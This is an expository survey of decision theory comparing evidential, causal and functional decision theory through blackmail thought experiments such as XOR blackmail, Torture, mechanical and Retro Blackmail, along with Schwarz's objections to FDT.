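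Treutlein (2017) offers a different reply in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*. If the predictor forecasts by simulating the agent, the agent can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation, since a simulation that knew it was one would be useless for the forecast. Treutlein argues that this uncertainty makes decision theories more "updateless", meaning that the agent reasons more as she would have before learning which situation she was in. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* applies the same idea to a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes.

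Whether this makes Eve refuse depends on how she reasons about the possibility that she is the simulated Eve. Suppose the predictor runs one simulation, in which Eve reads the letter, and the simulated Eve cares about the real one's money. If Eve pays, two Eves read the letter when the house is sound and one does when it is infested. If she refuses, one reads it when the house is sound and two do when it is infested. On one view, the number of readers doesn't affect the probability of each situation, so the chance of termites stays at 1% whatever she does, and she refuses. On another view, she should weight each situation by the number of readers in it. Her probability of termites is then about 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses. Avoiding the extra risk is worth far more than $1,000, so she pays. The reply also does not work against a predictor who forecasts without simulating anyone,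 perhaps by looking up how Eve answered earlier letters.

Arif Ahmed defends EDT without appealing to simulations. In his 2021 book *Evidential Decision Theory*, he accepts that EDT recommends acts that signal good news without causing it, and he finds this defensible. He rejects the idea that choices come from a part of the person that can intervene in the world without being affected by it, and says decision-making is as open to outside influence as digestion is.

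This is a reasonable challenge to Carl, who imagines paying the predictor while living in an infested house, which the set-up rules out. It is less effective against Fiona, who also refuses to pay but never imagines the predictor making a mistake.

Ahmed also disputes Lewis's comparison of the evidential agent to an ostrich. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, he would reserve the word "ostrich" for a theory that recommended manipulating one's beliefs directly, such as by taking a pill that made everything seem fantastic. EDT does not recommend the pill, since taking it is no evidence that things are going well. Eve's belief when she pays is also true, because payers who get the letter do have sound houses. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and don't want to argue over the definition, but they think EDT is flawed whatever the flaw is called. They constructed a case in which payers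 have no such advantage.

### The Torture case

In their case, a gang has kidnapped John and tossed a fair coin in private. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First he spends two rounds in a cell where a light flashes once each round. After heads, the light is 90% likely to be green and 10% likely to be red, and after tails these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it is certain to flash red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory. John is sure that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he now sees a red light.

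If John doesn't pay, his probability of torture is 0.9. If he does pay, he may see red in both rounds. In that case he rigged the second light, so it gives him no evidence, and the first light leaves the probability at 0.9. He may instead see green and then red, and the two signals cancel out to give 0.5. Unless he is certain that he is in the first round, his probability of torture is between 0.5 and 0.9. Paying therefore makes torture look less likely, so EDT recommends it. But the coin has already landed, and Carl and Fiona would both keep the dollar.

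Isaacs and Levinstein accept that XOR blackmail also counts against EDT, but they think Torture is stronger evidence. Torture needs only John's ordinary knowledge of how he behaves, not an exotic predictor, and it shows an evidential agent paying to tamper with a signal. Eve also can't say here that people who follow her advice do better, because the captors torture payers exactly as often as everyone else. Payers just see more red lights, which makes each light a less reliable sign of torture.

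Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone with migraines who gets a warning from a biotech company the day before each attack. For an extra fee, the company will also send false warnings at random, which would make every warning less alarming. EDT would not advise her to pay for false warnings in the future, since they don't change her risk of migraine. But when a warning arrives, she would be glad to learn that she had paid for false ones in the past. John pays now to get that kind of evidence about what he did earlier.

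They distinguish this from cases where an evidential agent has a practical reason to avoid information. In one version of Newcomb's problem, Eve can pay $1 to stop the experimenters from revealing what is in box B before she chooses. If she knew the contents, she would take both boxes, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left box B empty. Paying therefore protects her from a later choice that she now thinks is bad, while John faces no such choice.

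The calculation for Torture relies on a disputed view about self-locating belief, which is belief about who, when or where one is. It assumes that "this light is red" can give John more information about the coin than "I see red at least once". Some philosophers deny this, a position known as the Relevance Limiting Thesis. On their view, John's probability of torture is about 84% whether or not he pays, so under EDT he should keep his dollar.

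Isaacs and Levinstein say that most philosophers reject the thesis, but they give a version that avoids it. A second coin decides which of the two lights is bright and which is dim, so John never has the same experience twice. When he sees a dim red light, his probability of torture is about 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't, so he still pays. They say that all the major views of self-locating belief support these figures. For readers who think that memory loss is itself a failure of rationality, they suggest replacing the two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike.

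They concede that a ratification requirement would plausibly change EDT's advice to John, but they reject such requirements, partly because these sometimes rule out every available act. An evidentialist who accepts that consequence has a way out of Torture, and also out of XOR blackmail if the predictor forecasts decisions rather than the acts that follow them.

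## Mechanical blackmail: refusing after the threat has been made

A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it on the internet, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, she cannot stop it. It stops only if the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours. She doesn't want to expose herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim would pay. The victim receives a letter saying that the program is running and must decide whether to pay.

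Soares and Fallenstein published the first version, Counterfactual Blackmail, in 2015. It again involves a stock-trading AI system and a researcher who has read its source code. This time the researcher has built a computer virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. The virus stays dormant for a day after its release, and only a payment of $100 million will keep it from activating.

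Eve (EDT) and Carl (CDT) both pay, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. Paying does stop the program, so Eve isn't managing the news, and Carl, who considers only the effects of his actions, makes the same choice. If they are making a mistake, it must come from what they have in common, which is that both take the threat as given before comparing their options.

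Fiona (FDT) doesn't take the letter as given. As in XOR blackmail, the output of her decision function affects the forecast, and so whether a letter comes. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees payment and starts the program, and Fiona loses $1,000. If it is "refuse", the blackmailer foresees refusal and leaves her alone, and she loses nothing, so she refuses. An infallible blackmailer therefore never sends her the letter, and the interesting case is a blackmailer who can be wrong.

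### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

Let e be the probability that the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. If Fiona refuses, she loses e × $1,000,000 on average. If she pays, she always gets the letter and loses $1,000. She therefore refuses if e is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 0.09% error rate, where refusing costs $900 on average, so she refuses. They say she pays if the rate is "0.011%", but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They probably meant 0.11%, where refusing would cost $1,100.

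The calculation assumes that people who would pay always get a letter. If they get one only with probability d, and refusers get one with probability e, Fiona compares expected losses of d × $1,000 and e × $1,000,000. She refuses only if payers are more than a thousand times as likely as refusers to receive a threat. Some blackmailers threaten everyone without predicting who will pay. In that case d and e are equal, and Fiona pays, as Eve and Carl do. So FDT recommends refusing only when being someone who refuses makes threats sufficiently less likely.

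When the error rate is 0.09%, Fiona still refuses after receiving the letter. She knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will lose her $1,000,000, which she could save by paying $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. They say that she should choose the output with the better average result, even if it leads to a very bad one in her actual situation.

### Binding oneself in advance

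Eve and Carl would each pay up to $1,000 to bind themselves to refuse before an infallible blackmailer made her forecast, since otherwise they would lose $1,000 to her. Carl pays when the letter comes, but if he were designing a machine to face this blackmailer, he would build one that refuses.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a way to get this benefit without a separate act of commitment. An agent can choose a *policy*, which fixes in advance what to do on each possible observation, and then follow it, rather than choosing an act after seeing the letter. Suppose Carl compares policies from his standpoint before the forecast. A policy of refusing causes the blackmailer to leave him alone, so he picks that one and sticks to it if a letter comes anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a note that they too would prefer FDT to choose policies rather than single acts, and that as far as they can tell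 the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

Choosing policies doesn't protect Carl from every blackmailer, however. In Retro Blackmail, another of Soares and Fallenstein's cases, the researcher has a copy of the trading system's *original* source code. The system knows this, and before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, it has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will refuse. The researcher uses the original code to work out whether the system will rewrite itself.

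Suppose the system follows CDT. The researcher's forecast depends on what the original code would do, and nothing the system does now can affect that. If the original code would lead to the rewrite, the researcher won't release the virus whatever the system does. Otherwise, the researcher will release it, and a system that has bound itself to refuse will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. The rewrite therefore never helps the system and may cost it $50 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a system that was sure of being blackmailed would pay $49 million to avoid the rewrite. A version of CDT that chooses policies fails in the same way, because a policy chosen now doesn't affect the old code either.

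A system that followed Fiona's rule would treat its decision and the researcher's forecast as depending on the same function. If the function returns "rewrite", the researcher foresees this and doesn't release the virus. An evidential agent who chose policies could also escape, since her choice would be strong evidence of what the original code leads to.

Retro Blackmail is a more serious problem for software than for people. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that hardly anyone has been predicting our earlier selves accurately enough for it to matter. It suggests that people should commit now to whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. This gives the same practical advice as FDT, but people can see refusing as loyalty to their past selves and don't have to believe that it is rational once the letter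 has come.

### Paying a dollar to avoid ruin

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it, and he published his objections in 2018. His *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a woman who can keep a ruinous secret quiet by paying a blackmailer $1 once. He thinks she should obviously pay. People who refuse to pay may seldom get blackmailed, but she already has been, and "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and that the victim is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone in future.

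If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, Fiona refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected in 2022 that FDT recommends paying when the demand is small enough. Schwarz agreed that it may, but replied that some fallible blackmailer would still be reliable enough for Fiona to refuse. He is right, because if the error rate is one in ten million, refusing costs 10 cents on average and paying costs $1. Fiona therefore refuses to pay, even though refusing means certain ruin once she has been threatened.

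*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, objects that setting ruin against $1 distorts our judgement by tempting us to choose the safe option out of fear. That may explain why the example is so vivid, but Schwarz's point doesn't depend on such a large gap between the amounts. Someone who already has the letter is better off paying whenever the threatened loss is larger than the demand.

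*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, an essay defending FDT, replies that we shouldn't define a decision problem by its unluckiest outcome. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins $100 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Accepting it isn't foolish just because the coin was going to land tails. But someone who accepts the bet doesn't know how the coin will land, whereas Fiona has already read the letter.

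The essay has a better argument for the case where she knows. Before the forecast, the victim wants her later self to refuse, but after the letter her later self wants to pay. The essay argues that the later preference shouldn't automatically win, since both belong to the same person. Following the earlier preference makes her better off in general, and the essay offers little support for the later one except that it *feels* rational. A causal decision theorist will answer that the later self has more information and is the one who has to choose.

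The essay also mentions a compromise it attributes to the philosopher David Gauthier, who thought it rational to abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave one worse off than never having made it. This doesn't help much against a blackmailer. Someone who has the letter and refuses loses $1,000,000, while without a commitment she would have paid $1,000, so under Gauthier's rule she should pay. A good predictor will foresee this and threaten her.

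Other defenders of FDT say that the victim can't be sure she is real, since she may exist only in the blackmailer's forecast. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that no choice of his could make him merely hypothetical.

### Counting everyone or only those threatened

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that people who follow it do better. Schwarz doubts this, because it depends on which people one compares. With 10,000 people who would pay, 10,000 who would refuse, and an error rate of 0.09%, all the payers get a letter but only nine of the refusers do.

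| | Average loss, everyone | Average loss, people who get a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Would refuse | $900 | $1,000,000 |

The same comparison was misleading in XOR blackmail, where, among those who got a letter, only the refusers had termites. Here the recipients all face the same threat, and the nine refusers lose $1,000,000 because they refuse. Schwarz can therefore compare recipients without making Eve's mistake about the termites. But his comparison leaves out the 9,991 refusers who never had to choose.

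Defenders of FDT think this is the most important fact about the case. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn discusses a blackmailer who has only a one in a googol (10^100) chance of threatening someone who would refuse, and asks which decision theory a person who might meet such a blackmailer would want to run. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* replies that this is the wrong question, because a decision theory should identify which acts are rational, not what kind of agent it is best to be.

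Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents when results are averaged over a whole population. He prefers to test a theory on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them, though he says he can't prove that his test is better. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* compares the dispute to an old one in game theory about whether to honour a commitment that is no longer beneficial. According to the essay, critics judge the situation the agent has ended up in while defenders judge the policy, and the word "rational" doesn't settle who is right.

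Schwarz also gives a case, Procreation, in which he thinks FDT agents do worse by any reasonable count. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT advised against having children, he might never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. A man who follows CDT has no children and a better life. One commenter objected that the comparison is unfair, because only the FDT agent's existence depends on what FDT recommends. Another argued that the father can't have faced the same choice unless his own existence depended on it in the same way. Schwarz replied that the son only needs *reason to believe* that the choices were the same.

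Even if the aim is to build agents who do well, Schwarz thinks FDT isn't the only way to do it. If Carl had enough pride or desire for revenge, he would rather bring the blackmailer down with him than submit. In mechanical blackmail, he refuses if he values doing so at more than $999,000, and a blackmailer who knows he would refuse leaves him alone. To design an agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would give it CDT and suitable feelings about other people.

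The commenter who had raised the size of the demand objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy for achieving them. Fiona and vengeful Carl also act differently when a blackmailer threatens everyone regardless of how they will respond. Fiona pays her $1,000, while Carl still refuses and loses $1,000,000. Someone who cares only about money would not want Carl's temperament, though Carl may think his revenge was worth the loss.

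### Fair problems

People who follow FDT would do badly in a world where someone punished them for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem itself. They consider Newcomb's problem fair because the predictor cares only whether people take one box, not why. By the same standard, mechanical blackmail seems fair, since the blackmailer cares only whether the victim would pay. But most people who would refuse never get a letter, so for the problem to count as fair, their "behaviour" has to include what they *would* do if they got one.

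Schwarz asks what kind of dependence the definition refers to. If it is evidential, Eve will often do best. If it is causal, the kind Carl cares about, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. He concludes that FDT does best only if "fair" is interpreted in a way tailored to it.

Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022) adds a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A transparent box again holds $1,000, but the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the *original* Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, so Carl leaves with $1,001,000 and Fiona with $1,000. Schwarz can't see why this is any less fair than the original. Yudkowsky and Soares had already ruled out such cases because the payoff depends on what the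 agent would do in a different problem. That difference is real, but it doesn't show which problems people are more likely to meet. A commenter argued that people often reward those they expect to be trustworthy, whereas predictors like the one in Newcomb's Revenge are rare.

Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that their definition isn't precise enough. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The outcome depends only on what people do, yet Fiona always loses and Carl may win. They think the proper comparison is with a game in which Carl has to act differently from a copy of himself, but they have no general method for converting one problem into the other.

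### Supposing what cannot happen

Schwarz's remaining objections concern how Fiona evaluates refusing. In the hypothetical where her function returns "refuse", an infallible blackmailer sends no letter, so she judges refusing entirely by a situation in which nobody refuses. Schwarz points out that this can't answer the question "What would happen if I refused?", since if she refused, she would refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares should say instead that she is asking what would happen if FDT *recommended* refusing. They could accept this without changing any of their calculations. Fiona would then be assessing a policy of refusing threats, which can be valuable because it prevents threats from being made.

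The harder problem is that Fiona's function in fact returns "refuse", so the hypothetical in which she pays is logically impossible. Philosophers call such a supposition a *counterpossible*. Schwarz notes that mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions in proofs by contradiction, but there they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if FDT returned "pay", the blackmailer would both send the letter and not send it.

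Fiona therefore has to stop drawing conclusions at some point, but there is no agreed account of where. If she remains certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out, her probabilities no longer obey the usual laws. It is also unclear how much else she should change when she supposes that her function returns "pay" for this letter, such as whether it would still return "refuse" for a slightly different one. If it would not, she might choose an act here because of the advantages of some other act elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid these questions by giving Fiona a graph that someone has already drawn by hand.

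They reply that Carl is no better off. If the world is deterministic, he too can perform only one act, and he compares it with acts that he can't perform. Schwarz disagrees. When Carl imagines taking one box, he can imagine being a person whose decision function returns "one box", and such a person isn't mathematically impossible. Schwarz wonders why Fiona couldn't likewise suppose that she is the kind of agent who pays.

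*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to avoid counterpossibles. Its agent first works out what CDT recommends, then looks for things in the world that match her own decision process, using ordinary methods such as inspecting code or testing a predictor's record with randomised trials. She departs from CDT only if a different policy has a higher expected value after she allows for the chance that the match isn't real. She would have to be more than 99.9% confident that the blackmailer's forecast tracked her decision before refusing a demand for $1,000, assuming that she would get the threat anyway if it didn't.
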